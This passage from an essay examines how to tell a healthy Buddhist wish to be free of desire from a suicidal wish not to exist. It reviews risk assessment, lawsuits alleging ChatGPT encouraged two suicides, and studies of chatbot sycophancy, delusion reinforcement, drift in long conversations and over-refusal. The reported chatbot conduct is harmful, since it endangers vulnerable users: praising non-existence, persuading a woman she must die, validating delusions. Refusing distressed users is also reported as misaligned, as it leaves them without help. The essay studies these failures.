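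Spiritual bypassing and the craving for non-existence can also combine. The person who believes they deserve nothing might come across the teaching that there is no fixed self. At first they use it for bypassing, telling themselves that there is nobody here to be ashamed so that they can stop thinking about the shame. After some months they begin to look forward to the day when meditation will have removed the self completely, leaving nobody who could be ashamed. They now crave non-existence too, and they can describe the wish respectably in the terms of the same teaching they used to avoid the shame. A teacher who heard only that they no longer felt like anybody might mistake this for progress.

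None of the research on bypassing shows how often people who use religion to avoid a feeling come to wish they could stop existing. Most probably never do, but some people do both. In the study of Pentecostal women, whose churches treated emotional distress as a spiritual failing, some kept up an appearance of strength until severe distress, including suicidal thoughts, made it impossible. Patel and Kumar write that these women often saw only then what they had been doing. People who knew them from church may have had no warning, because the women had looked strong until then.

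## Telling a wholesome wish from a harmful one

Buddhist practitioners worry about confusing the two wishes. Abhayagiri's index of talks lists a question from 2024 about "the healthy desire to have something fall away", and one from February 2025 about how to develop disenchantment without going to the extreme of aversion or craving for non-existence. For Buddhists, the difference is in the person's mind, but a teacher, a friend or an AI assistant has to judge from what the person says and does.

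### Six signs

The signs in this table come from the Buddhist texts and from research on depression, self-punishment and bypassing. They are better used as a guide to what to ask about than added up as a scale, because nobody seems to have tested them together and because a clear statement that someone wants to die matters more than several reassuring answers.

| What to look at | Suggests a wholesome wish | Suggests a harmful wish |
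|---|---|---|
| What the person wants to end | A particular craving or habit | Themselves, or all experience |
| The feeling behind the wish | Clarity, perhaps with some sadness or impatience | Disgust, shame or exhaustion |
| What they still value | They can name people, work or pleasures they would be glad to keep | Nothing seems worth keeping, or they think they should not want it |
| How they treat themselves and others | They look after themselves and have attention to spare for other people | They neglect or punish themselves, or withdraw from other people |
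| How the wish began | It grew gradually, with no recent loss behind it | It followed a bereavement, a break-up, a failure or an illness |
| What rest and company do to it | It stays much the same after a good night's sleep or an evening with friends | It fades when they are rested or with people they like |

The early texts give most weight to what the person wants to end and to whether disenchantment or disgust lies behind the wish.

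Some evidence supports asking what a person still values. Cenkner, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Meaning in Life Buffers the Within‐Person Relationships*, followed 37 adults in an intensive therapy programme in California for 21 days. Four times a day, the participants reported how much they felt like a burden, how well they fitted in with others, and any thoughts of suicide. In the last survey of the day, they also rated how well they understood their life's meaning. On days when this rating was higher than usual for them, feeling like a burden and feeling that they did not belong were both less strongly linked to suicidal thoughts the next day. A higher rating did not clearly reduce those thoughts by itself. The study was small, and understanding the meaning of one's life is not quite the same as having things one would be glad to keep.

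The effect of rest and company is harder to interpret. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* (2026), Großmann, Lühr and colleagues asked 51 adolescents in three German psychiatric hospitals about suicidal thoughts seven times a day for a week. About 42% of the variation in their answers came from changes within the same person. Passive thoughts, such as that life was not worth living, were weaker when the adolescents were physically active, but did not differ significantly when they were alone. Company in hospital mostly meant other patients and staff. The researchers cite another study in which young adults had weaker suicidal thoughts when they were not alone.

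Some of the adolescents' thoughts hardly changed all week, so a persistent wish to be free of desire could be either a settled aspiration or a symptom of severe, constant depression. A wish that disappears after a good night's sleep probably wasn't a settled aspiration, but it can return the next evening, so the person may still be at risk.

### Applying the signs to the four users

The experienced meditator matches every entry in the wholesome column. She wants to spend less of her day comparing herself with colleagues, she likes her work and her friends, and no loss prompted her request. An assistant could reasonably believe her, although her answers might no longer be true six months later.

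The depressed man fits most of the harmful column, but the table doesn't show whether by "rest" he means a break or an end to existing, which is the most urgent question about him. He may still value things, because anhedonia can stop a person from feeling how much their friends matter to them. It would help to ask what he enjoyed a year ago and when that changed.

A person who believes they deserve nothing would be easy to miss. If an assistant asked what they wanted to end, they might answer "my selfishness", which sounds like a particular craving. They may be very kind to others, and could describe giving up the better room as generosity. The problem shows when they compare themselves with others, because they would probably tell a friend in the same position to take the room.

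The bereft woman fits neither column because she wants to end her grief, not a craving she has examined or her own existence. Her wish began with a loss, but many people's sincere interest in Buddhism begins that way too. The loss is therefore more useful as a reason to ask how she is managing without her partner than as a way to judge her wish.

The table would work least well for someone like the calm annihilationists of ancient India, who might be kind, well rested and untouched by any recent loss. Only the first row would distinguish them from the meditator, and only if they described their aim frankly. A Buddhist teacher would say they had misunderstood the goal, but they might be in no danger. Because the table has a single column for harmful wishes, it cannot separate a mistake about *nibbāna* from a risk to someone's life.

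### How meditation teachers decide

In *Progress or Pathology?*, Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues (2020) studied how people in Buddhist communities decide whether a difficult experience is progress, illness or something that needs help. They analysed interviews with 60 Western Buddhists who had run into difficulties and with 32 meditation teachers, some of whom were also clinicians.

They found eleven criteria. Several concern what the experience is like, how much distress it causes, how long it lasts, whether the person can control it, and whether they can still doubt that what they perceive is real. Others concern the person's health history, how well they function, the circumstances in which the experience began, and its later effects. Teachers also considered whether the experience fitted the community's beliefs, and whether they themselves had the skill and time to deal with it.

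Most of these criteria had exceptions. In the Theravāda tradition, terror can be an expected stage of insight, so distress alone was not enough to identify a problem. One teacher contrasted a student who feels terror and stays sitting with one who has to run out of the room. Teachers also disagreed about whether trouble functioning indicated illness. One defined mental illness largely by it, while another had seen people struggle with ordinary tasks long after a retreat without being ill. (In a comment that Abhayagiri records, the monk Ñāṇiko says lay people with highly developed meditation practice function well in the world.) But teachers consistently thought suicidality needed intervention, and nobody explained it as a stage of the path, even when it was brief.

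The teachers' ways of recognising depression were less convincing. Some Buddhists use "dark night", a phrase from the Christian mystic John of the Cross, for the painful stages of insight. One teacher said that a dark night, unlike depression, ends in "breaking out into equanimity". That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who is suffering now and can't know how it will end. Lindahl and colleagues point out that teachers who judge by the eventual outcome may recommend more meditation to someone it is harming. These teachers can also credit meditation when things turn out well and blame something else when they don't.

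Another teacher took the absence of stressful events as a sign that a student's low mood was part of the path. This test has a similar weakness to asking whether a wish began with a loss, because people can become depressed when nothing in particular has gone wrong.

Practitioners could also misjudge themselves. One resisted a psychiatric diagnosis for many years because "I always just thought I needed more practice". Another later realised that she had been dissociating, or cutting herself off from her own experience, and that this had made her look like a "good Zen student". Her teachers would have needed to know her well to tell the difference.

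Several teachers said much the same. One was reluctant to judge whether a student was in the stages of insight without following them through the process, because "a one-time report, it's hard to know". Another, who was also a clinician, doubted that they could tell such conditions apart in an emergency room. An AI assistant with only one message is in a worse position than either. If it remembers months of conversation, it has more evidence, but only what the person chose to type.

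In many cases, teachers and practitioners cared less about whether an experience was religious or pathological than about whether the person needed support. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for judging a wish to be free of desire. One can ask whether the depressed man is eating without first deciding whether his detachment is spiritual. The interviews cannot establish which criteria are accurate, because the researchers did not ask about them systematically or follow people to see whose judgement proved right.

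### What clinicians can and cannot predict

Clinicians who assess suicide risk have a narrower task than meditation teachers, and far more research to guide them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, summarises how clinicians assess risk. They combine what a person says, including indirect remarks about being a burden, with what they know of the person's circumstances and past. Earlier suicide attempts and self-harm are the best predictors, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

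Many clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale as a common language for severity. Its levels of suicidal thinking range from a wish to be dead to an intention to act on a specific plan, and it covers past behaviour separately. A wish not to exist would belong at or near the lowest level, but it is still not safe to ignore, because people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. The scale also measures only suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so someone could answer no to every question and still be using Buddhism to punish themselves.

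Even good assessments predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) discusses a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group.

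NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance for mental health practitioners, calls it unacceptable to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. Every day in the UK, about five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide, and staff had rated four of the five as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings may still be informative. If staff had rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk, for example, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths and would be nearly five times as likely to die by suicide as the rest. But if staff helped only that 5%, they would neglect most of the people who were going to die.

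Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that the developers of the national guideline on which NHS England builds drew firm conclusions about risk tools from very little evidence. Their criticism may be fair, but it is a reason to study the tools further, and does not show that anyone can safely use a risk score to decide who gets help.

Machine learning has not solved the problem of predicting who will self-harm or die by suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms correctly classified as low risk 91–95% of the people who did not go on to harm themselves, but only 6–17% of those they classified as high risk went on to self-harm or die by suicide.

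### Why a question is better than a block

An assistant should find it easier to detect a craving for non-existence that someone has now than to predict what they will do next year. But false alarms would still be a problem, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 1,000 people tell an assistant they want to be free of desire, and craving for non-existence drives the wish in 100 of them. An automatic check catches 80 of these 100 people and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 135 of the other 900, or 15%. Although the check is fairly good, only 80 of the 215 people it flags, or 37%, are true cases.

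Most of the flags are wrong because people without the craving outnumber those with it nine to one. If only 20 of the 1,000 had it, the same check would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 147 others, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Spittal and colleagues illustrate the same effect with real rates of self-harm and suicide, using a hypothetical algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who will not. Among people who have just left hospital after self-harm, 66% of its warnings about further self-harm would be right, compared with only 0.1% of its warnings about suicide in the general population.

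If the assistant refuses everyone the check flags, it turns away 135 people with an ordinary aspiration, some of whom may conclude they should hide it. It also turns away the 80 people the check flagged correctly, just when they have said something that could lead to help. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that ending a conversation and displaying a crisis number may not be adequate support. The 20 people the check missed still start a programme that could harm them.

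The assistant could instead ask an open question about what the person hopes will end, and wait for an answer before starting the programme. Mistakes would then do much less harm. The meditator spends a minute explaining about her colleagues, and some of the 80 may say what they really mean. Because the question takes so little time, the assistant can also ask it of all 1,000 people, including the 20 whom the check would have missed. Nielssen and colleagues recommend something similar for mental health services. They think services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care, because services cannot reliably identify which patients will die.

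Two meta-analyses give some evidence against the worry that asking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, which covered 13 articles, found no significant harm from asking. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* found that suicidal thoughts were slightly weaker afterwards. Neither is about chatbots, so they apply here only by analogy, but they make it less likely that a gentle question would be dangerous in itself.

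How the assistant asks also matters. NHS England advises practitioners to explore what people mean by phrases such as "there's not much point any longer", and the assistant should do the same with "I want to be free of desire". NHS England also warns against leading questions such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which invite a no. Even after an open question, practitioners should not take a denial at face value, because people may hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear. The assistant would still miss some people, so it should keep listening after a reassuring answer. If someone says they intend to kill themselves tonight, they need urgent help, and the assistant should not respond by asking about their spiritual aims.

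### Can the suspicion be proved wrong?

A suspicious listener can redescribe any aspiration as a craving, including the aspiration to stop craving. A sceptic could therefore object that nobody can prove they don't crave non-existence, much as nobody could disprove Patel and Kumar's theory if distress and contentment both counted as evidence for it.

This is a good objection to Sumedho's use of the term, which is so broad that it covers almost any goal. To avoid this problem, a listener has to decide beforehand what would count against the suspicion. The meditator, for example, might name several things she would be glad to keep, look forward to living without the habit, and forgive herself when it returns. If she does all this, the listener should drop the suspicion and not look for a deeper one.

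Reassuring explanations can be just as hard to disprove. Lindahl and colleagues criticise "vague and unfalsifiable constructs" such as purification, the belief that painful experiences during practice are impurities leaving the practitioner. When one practitioner was having debilitating flashbacks to childhood sexual abuse, another told her they were "just part of the purification". If pain is a sign of purification, no amount of it can show that something is wrong. Some teachers used circular reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. They explained every serious difficulty by a psychiatric or traumatic history and assumed there must be one even when the student could not think of any, though only 32% of the practitioners reported a psychiatric history.

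This answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because for some calm and reticent people no available evidence would show what they want to end. Others could still find out whether such a person is sleeping, eating and glad to be alive, and offer help if not.

The other worry is that the signs make renunciation look like an illness. A woman about to become a Buddhist nun may give away her furniture, end a relationship and lose interest in her career, which might alarm a doctor who knew nothing else about her. The table could mislead in the same way if someone used it to count how much she has given up.

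Psychiatrists already allow for some religious practices. Lindahl and colleagues quote the DSM-5's advice not to diagnose a disorder when people deliberately bring on a sense of unreality through meditation, although some people later lose control of it and come to fear it. They also warn against treating valuable experiences as illness because they are painful, and suggest taking seriously the criteria that the meditator would want others to use. That is harder when someone is manic or deluded and may not be able to judge their own interests.

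To tell which kind of wish a future nun has, one could ask, among other things, what she is giving things up for and whether she can still enjoy ordinary things such as breakfast. She may be looking forward to years of practice in the company of other nuns, or she may hope that nobody in a monastery will notice that she has stopped wanting to live. She might find explaining this tiresome, but the people ordaining her would presumably want to know too.

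## How chatbots have responded to wishes not to exist

Asking someone what they hope will end helps only if the assistant responds well to the answer, and chatbots have not always done so. Two families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicide, partly in religious language. Researchers have also measured how often various models discourage self-harm, overlook distress or go along with a dangerous belief. The lawsuits concern real people but give only one side's account, and several of the experiments, though more systematic, rely on invented users.

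### The Austin Gordon lawsuit

Austin Gordon, who lived in Colorado, started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly to write silly stories and inside jokes. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*, an article about Gordon and his former partner, Megan Jones, reports that he told the chatbot he loved it on Valentine's Day 2024, just to see what would happen, and it replied that it appreciated him too. By 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, it replied, "I love you too." Gordon had abruptly broken up with Jones and wanted her back. ChatGPT promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did.

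Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports that the son was in therapy and taking medication. He called the chatbot Juniper, and it called him Seeker.

Gordon died in the autumn of 2025, aged 40. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 January 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387*. She alleges that ChatGPT claimed to know her son better than anyone else, and that in October it turned his favourite childhood book into an argument for letting go of life. According to the complaint, as reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, the chatbot described the end of existence at length as peaceful and nothing to fear. When Gordon said he was having a religious experience during the conversation, ChatGPT allegedly praised him. Police found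 his body three days after the conversation ended.

The people who overreach in *Held by Views* also call the destruction of the self peaceful, but they do so because they are disgusted with their own being, whereas Gray says her son told ChatGPT that he did not want to die. If she is right, much of the praise for non-existence came from the chatbot. The assistant would then have been voicing the annihilationist view to a grieving man, more than responding to a craving for non-existence that he brought to it.

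The alleged reassurance matters as much as the praise because fear of ceasing to exist can protect a person in danger, and someone who has been talked out of that fear may sound calm without being safer. Gray also says that her son had heard about another ChatGPT user's suicide and worried that the chatbot was manipulating him. A friend or therapist who heard this worry or his wish to live could have used either to help him.

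An OpenAI spokesperson called Gordon's death a "very tragic situation" and told CBS News that the company was reviewing the filings. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress, calms conversations and directs people to real-world support, with help from mental health clinicians.

### The Christian Faith Madison lawsuit

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant and mother in Alabama, died in June 2025. Dupré (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman* that she began using ChatGPT six months earlier for help with emails and expenses. Her family's lawsuit, filed in California in June 2026 and made public in July, also concerns GPT-4o. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

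*ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026), a report by the news site AL.com, gives the main allegations. The family's lawyers say that ChatGPT became Madison's friend, then her love and finally her God. It allegedly convinced her that she was a prophet who would heal humanity, compiled her messages into religious texts that dwelt on pain and sacrifice, and persuaded her that she had to die to fulfil her destiny. According to the suit, it also promised that her soul was safe within its system and that she would return as a purified version of herself.

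This is closer to craving for existence, the thirst to go on being and to be someone important. It isn't a pure example, because the promise that her old form would die and a purified one would return implies that something was wrong with who she was. But Madison was allegedly looking forward to a future life, while Gordon was allegedly told that there would be nothing to endure. Someone who talks of needing to die is in danger whatever they believe follows death, and an assistant that looked only for a wish not to exist could have completely missed the danger Madison was in.

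San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order by Judge Stephen Murphy dated 3 February, grouped Gray's suit with eleven others against OpenAI and paused all twelve until the courts assigned a judge to oversee them. OpenAI supported the grouping, but two plaintiffs opposed it. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the Judicial Council of California has since ordered the coordination. In May, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still described the plaintiffs' claims as allegations. It is unclear whether the Madison suit has joined the group, and no court appears to have decided whether the allegations in either case are true.

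Chat records could establish what ChatGPT wrote, but a court would still have to decide whether it caused a death. Gordon had lost a relationship he cared about, and people have taken their own lives after such losses without any chatbot involved. Lawyers also choose the worst passages from months of messages, so a complaint doesn't reliably show how a chatbot usually responds.

### Agreement and borrowed words

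In the petition that led to the San Francisco order, the plaintiffs' lawyers blame several features of ChatGPT's design, including its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, constant availability and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers have studied some of these features separately from the lawsuits.

Sycophancy comes partly from training, because developers adjust their models towards the replies that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Agreeing with someone who wants to stop wanting things may not sound like flattery. If the person who believes they deserve nothing writes that they have given up the better room, an assistant might praise their generosity. The praise would be kind and perhaps deserved, but it would also reward them for acting on their shame.

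*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. It tested newer models on 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages each. After each user message, the model being tested received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply, which another model checked for 16 behaviours. Every model tested was less sycophantic than the original chatbots, whose replies were sycophantic 62.2% of the time. The figure was about 21% for GPT-5.4 and 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate among the newer models.

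When Moore and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o again, it was sycophantic only 35.5% of the time. They had expected a drop because they had deliberately picked conversations that went badly. The same caution applies to the lawsuits. A model that once wrote something terrible might respond much better to the same message a second time, though that wouldn't help the person who received the first reply.

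A chatbot can also agree with people by adopting their vocabulary. Suppose the depressed man calls his loss of interest "detachment", and the chatbot, to be considerate, uses the same word. After ten messages they are discussing how his detachment is deepening, and neither has mentioned depression. The chatbot may never have said anything false, but it has accepted his description and reasoned from it.

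The closest experiment is *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created 30 fictional users based on features of 40 real cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Some users believed that the AI was conscious or divine, some were emotionally dependent on it, and others believed they had received a spiritual revelation. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. The user grew steadily more distressed and finally disclosed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. In a matching set of conversations, the same users went through the same distress without the delusion. The 4,200 conversations included some in which the researchers gave the chatbots extra instructions.

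The chatbots recognised distress about equally well in both sets, but some of them stopped acting on it when the user had a delusion. Delusional framing reduced safety interventions, such as suggesting professional help, by a factor of up to 4.5. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, offered help to a distressed user who had no delusion. When the user gave the same behaviour a delusional meaning, the model validated self-harm as meaningful.

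Without extra instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of replies to deluded users, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for the three smallest models. So chatbots can avoid this failure, but people who use a small model on their own computer, or an app built on one, may still encounter it.

Aquilina and colleagues also found that the failures depended on how far a chatbot had accepted the user's premises, not on how much it validated their feelings. This is probably their most useful result for responding to the wish to be free of desire. An assistant can tell the depressed man that months without enjoyment sound miserable and still not agree that he is becoming enlightened.

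The comparison has limits, because Aquilina and colleagues did not measure whether chatbots copied words, and wanting to be free of desire is not a delusion. A model that treats a claim to be the messiah as a warning sign might readily accept that losing interest in friends is non-attachment, a respectable explanation that is sometimes true. Accepting a premise is also often right. An assistant that questioned whether the experienced meditator was really practising would serve her poorly.

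### Earlier replies and long conversations

A model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies treated a man's numbness as progress, the model is likely to keep doing so. He might also find it odd if the model congratulated him and then, two days later, asked whether he had seen a doctor.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of how its Claude models continue conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health problems. Its researchers took real conversations between users and older versions of Claude, some of which had responded badly, and had newer models carry on from the middle. The models treated the earlier replies as their own and tended to stay consistent with them, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared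 with 73% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for their predecessor, Opus 4.1.

Recovering from a sycophantic conversation was harder. In a similar test with a broader set of old conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had gone wrong, so many may have needed no correction, but the models can still be compared. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. The company thinks there is a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy.

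Anthropic's suggestion is a little at odds with the findings of Aquilina and colleagues, who did not trace the failures to emotional validation. Both could be right. A model can be warm without accepting a false premise, but it may be hard to train one that people experience as warm and that also disagrees with them at the right moments.

Longer conversations seem to make models less likely to discourage self-harm. Moore and colleagues gave models up to several hundred of the messages preceding each selected excerpt. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and 41.1% with 350 of them. The user's latest message was the same in both conditions.

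One explanation is that longer histories contain more bad replies for a model to stay consistent with. Moore and colleagues checked this by adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown each kind of behaviour. An extra hundred messages still raised the share of replies that encouraged a close relationship by about 6 percentage points and the share that encouraged delusions by about 4, and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4. There was no clear effect on sycophancy, so the drift does not seem to be just growing flattery. It is not obvious why length itself matters. Perhaps a warning sign affects the reply less when it is one sentence among several hundred messages, but that is a guess.

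This is discouraging for the programme in the earlier example, which involves a short conversation every evening. At ten messages an evening, four weeks comes to 280 messages. An assistant that would have asked the right question on the first night might be less likely to ask it on the twenty-eighth, when the person may have more to say. Some assistants start each conversation afresh or keep only a summary of earlier ones, but Moore and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

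Claude does better in the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues than in the real histories collected by Moore and colleagues, although both studies included Claude Haiku 4.5. Moore and colleagues report substantial rates of worrying behaviour in all the model families they tested, including GPT and Claude. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things, and partly because each model in the simulations wrote its own side of the conversation from the start, whereas in the real histories it had to continue from another chatbot's replies, which were often very bad. A model that would never have begun replying that way may continue to do so when earlier replies in the conversation already have. This can happen to ordinary users too, for instance when a company replaces the model behind an existing conversation.

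In *DelusionEval*, newer and larger models sometimes did worse. GPT-4o encouraged delusions about 50% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a close relationship in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the conversations were chosen for being harmful. A model graded the replies, and its grades differed from those of human graders about a fifth of the time.

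### Tests of responses to suicidal thoughts

People who are thinking about suicide often do not say so directly. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built an early test of how chatbots respond to indirect messages. They used a language model to generate messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts through everyday situations such as a factory closure. They kept the 1,308 messages that two human annotators agreed expressed such thoughts, and called the collection DeepSuiMind. They then had eight models reply to each message and used GPT-4 to judge whether the replies were suitable.

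The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to 86% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 also scored each reply out of 100, and scores below 60 counted as harmful. By this measure, about 1% of the best model's replies were harmful, compared with 20% of the worst model's. Replies scored lowest when the message had no particular situation behind it, such as debt or an exam, and only hinted at a link between the writer and death. A bare statement about wanting nothing gives a model even less information. All eight models are now well out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

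In a second round of the experiment, the researchers told the models that the writer had been "reflecting deeply on their place in the world" and had existential concerns, and asked them to respond carefully. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became rarer for six, so the results are mixed, although the researchers conclude that the change helped. The share of suitable replies from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, fell from 61% to 34%. Replies counted as suitable only if they went beyond general reassurance and encouraged the person to seek support, so the models may have become more cautious without becoming more useful. Describing someone's state of mind in philosophical terms evidently does not ensure that a chatbot recognizes they may be in danger.

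Every message in DeepSuiMind expressed suicidal thoughts, so a model could do well on the test by treating everyone as suicidal. The test does not measure how a model would treat the meditator.

In Anthropic's 2025 evaluations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to single messages involving a clear risk 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the time, respectively. They almost never refused harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. In longer conversations, where a good response might involve asking a clarifying question or offering resources without being overbearing, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

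The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on clear single messages, only slightly below its successors, but 56% in longer conversations. Testing only single messages would therefore have missed how often it mishandled longer conversations. Anthropic ran these tests without the instructions Claude receives in the company's app or the system that shows users a banner with crisis resources, so people using the app may have been somewhat better protected than the scores suggest.

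Anthropic also tested ambiguous single messages, including indirect expressions of distress, but published no score for them. These messages are the closest in its evaluations to "I want to be free of desire", and probably the hardest to grade. Anthropic says that users' intentions are often unclear and that there is not always one right response. It has released newer models since, so the published scores describe Claude at the end of 2025.

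In 2026, researchers paid more attention to what responses leave out. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. About half came from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. When the models had no special instructions, between 17.8% and 63.9% of their replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model, had at least one flaw on a checklist of risks. The main problem was inattention, meaning the reply did not properly address what the person had disclosed.

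Some models also refused to engage. Most of the eight rarely did, but Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on their source. The researchers traced these refusals to a pattern in the models' internal activity that also appears when they refuse harmful requests, so a model with this problem responds to "I can't go on" roughly as it would to a request for help committing a crime.

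Goel and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Telling the model which signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm the post contained made it engage more, but did not reliably make its replies safer.
- Suppressing the internal pattern behind refusals, which the researchers tried in two of the models, also increased engagement and sometimes made the replies riskier.
- A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risk. It told the model how to acknowledge what the person had said, check their immediate safety and help them find support.

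Aquilina and colleagues had a similar result. Asking a chatbot to assess the user's distress before replying did not make it safer with deluded users. Having it assess whether the user had a delusion and also work out how to respond did help, but safety interventions still did not return to the level for users without delusions. In both studies, recognising a problem was not enough without guidance on what to do about it. An assistant that had been taught the term *vibhava-taṇhā* and could spot it in a message might therefore still respond badly.

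These findings also bear on the court order Gray is seeking, along with damages. It would require ChatGPT to automatically end any conversation that turns to suicide or self-harm, refuse questions about either, and report suicidal thoughts to an emergency contact. Her request is understandable, since she believes that a conversation killed her son. But ending the conversation, like any automatic block, would turn away people who could have been helped. Goel and colleagues did not test automatic endings, but they argue that refusing to engage with a suicidal person can itself be a safety failure. The protocol they tested suggests that a chatbot can respond more safely without withdrawing.

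A person in crisis needs more than a good response that night. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, studied what happens in the following weeks. They built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 real people and varied the users' tone and knowledge of health. They ran 14,256 simulations, each made up of 60 sessions with an assistant that could remember earlier ones. In most simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Some users never mentioned it again, while others came back to it and recovered, got stuck or wavered between progress and hopelessness.

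The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice. But after a crisis it often made recommendations before the person was ready for them, especially when recovery had stalled, and it frequently left out things clinicians expected, such as following up and planning next steps. The user's writing style also affected how often and when it made recommendations. The researchers tested only one assistant, built on Google's Gemma 4 model, so other systems may do better.

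Premature advice would be especially risky in a programme for weakening desire. If a depressed man mentioned that he sometimes wished he did not exist, an assistant might respond well and then, two days later, return to its scheduled exercise on letting go of wants. Each reply would look fine on its own, but continuing the programme at all would be a mistake.

### A calm wish to stop wanting

None of these tests includes a person who calmly says, in spiritual language, that they want to stop wanting. That wish need not involve distress, a false belief or any mention of death. All the messages in DeepSuiMind express suicidal thoughts, and the posts used by Goel and colleagues came from people who had disclosed such thoughts or mentioned self-harm. Min and colleagues inserted an unmistakable crisis. Anthropic's evaluations covered suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. The users in the other two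 studies had delusions, and the spiritual delusions tended to involve prophecy and divine missions, similar to those described in the Madison suit.

Existing results apply only by analogy to a wish to be free of desire, and they could overstate or understate how well models would score on it. Models that respond well to clear danger may do worse when a message contains nothing obviously dangerous, as the low scores for the vaguest messages in DeepSuiMind suggest. But most people who express this wish are probably in no danger, so a model could simply agree with all of them and be right most of the time. Its average score would look good even though it failed the few people whose wish hid a craving not to exist.

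Researchers could test assistants using matched conversations like those Aquilina and colleagues used. Four simulated users, modelled on the meditator, the depressed man, the person who believes they deserve nothing and the bereft woman, would open with the same sentence and differ only in their reasons for saying it. They would reveal their circumstances only if the assistant asked, or gradually over several weeks. Researchers could then measure whether the assistant found out what each person wanted to end before offering its programme, and whether it stopped when the answers changed. They should also measure whether the meditator got the help she asked for without having to defend her religion, because otherwise an assistant that distrusted every user would look safest.

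Grading such a test would be difficult. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, human judges agreed well about whether a chatbot had confirmed a delusion, but much less about whether it had dismissed someone's emotions. Whether a reply has mistaken numbness for non-attachment is at least as hard to judge, and a psychiatrist and a Buddhist teacher might grade the same reply differently. Including both among the judges would at least show where they disagreed.

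## Whether a user's consent justifies helping to remove desire

Suppose an assistant asks someone what they hope will end, hears nothing alarming in the answer, and explains its programme for weakening desire. The person still wants it. Many people would say that the assistant may now go ahead, because adults can decide such things for themselves. Their argument has three premises:

1. A competent adult may have help changing their own desires.
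2. This user has asked for that help.
3. A sincere request authorises what it describes.

Therefore the assistant may help.

The argument works well in ordinary cases. Smokers ask counsellors to help them stop wanting cigarettes, and nobody thinks the counsellors wrong them by agreeing. The conclusion is also modest, since it permits the assistant to help without obliging it to. But the argument omits the premise that this user is competent to make this decision. It also relies on consent to justify more than consent usually does. A customer who lets an electrician in can't complain of trespass, but the electrician must still leave the wiring safe.

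### What the person has agreed to
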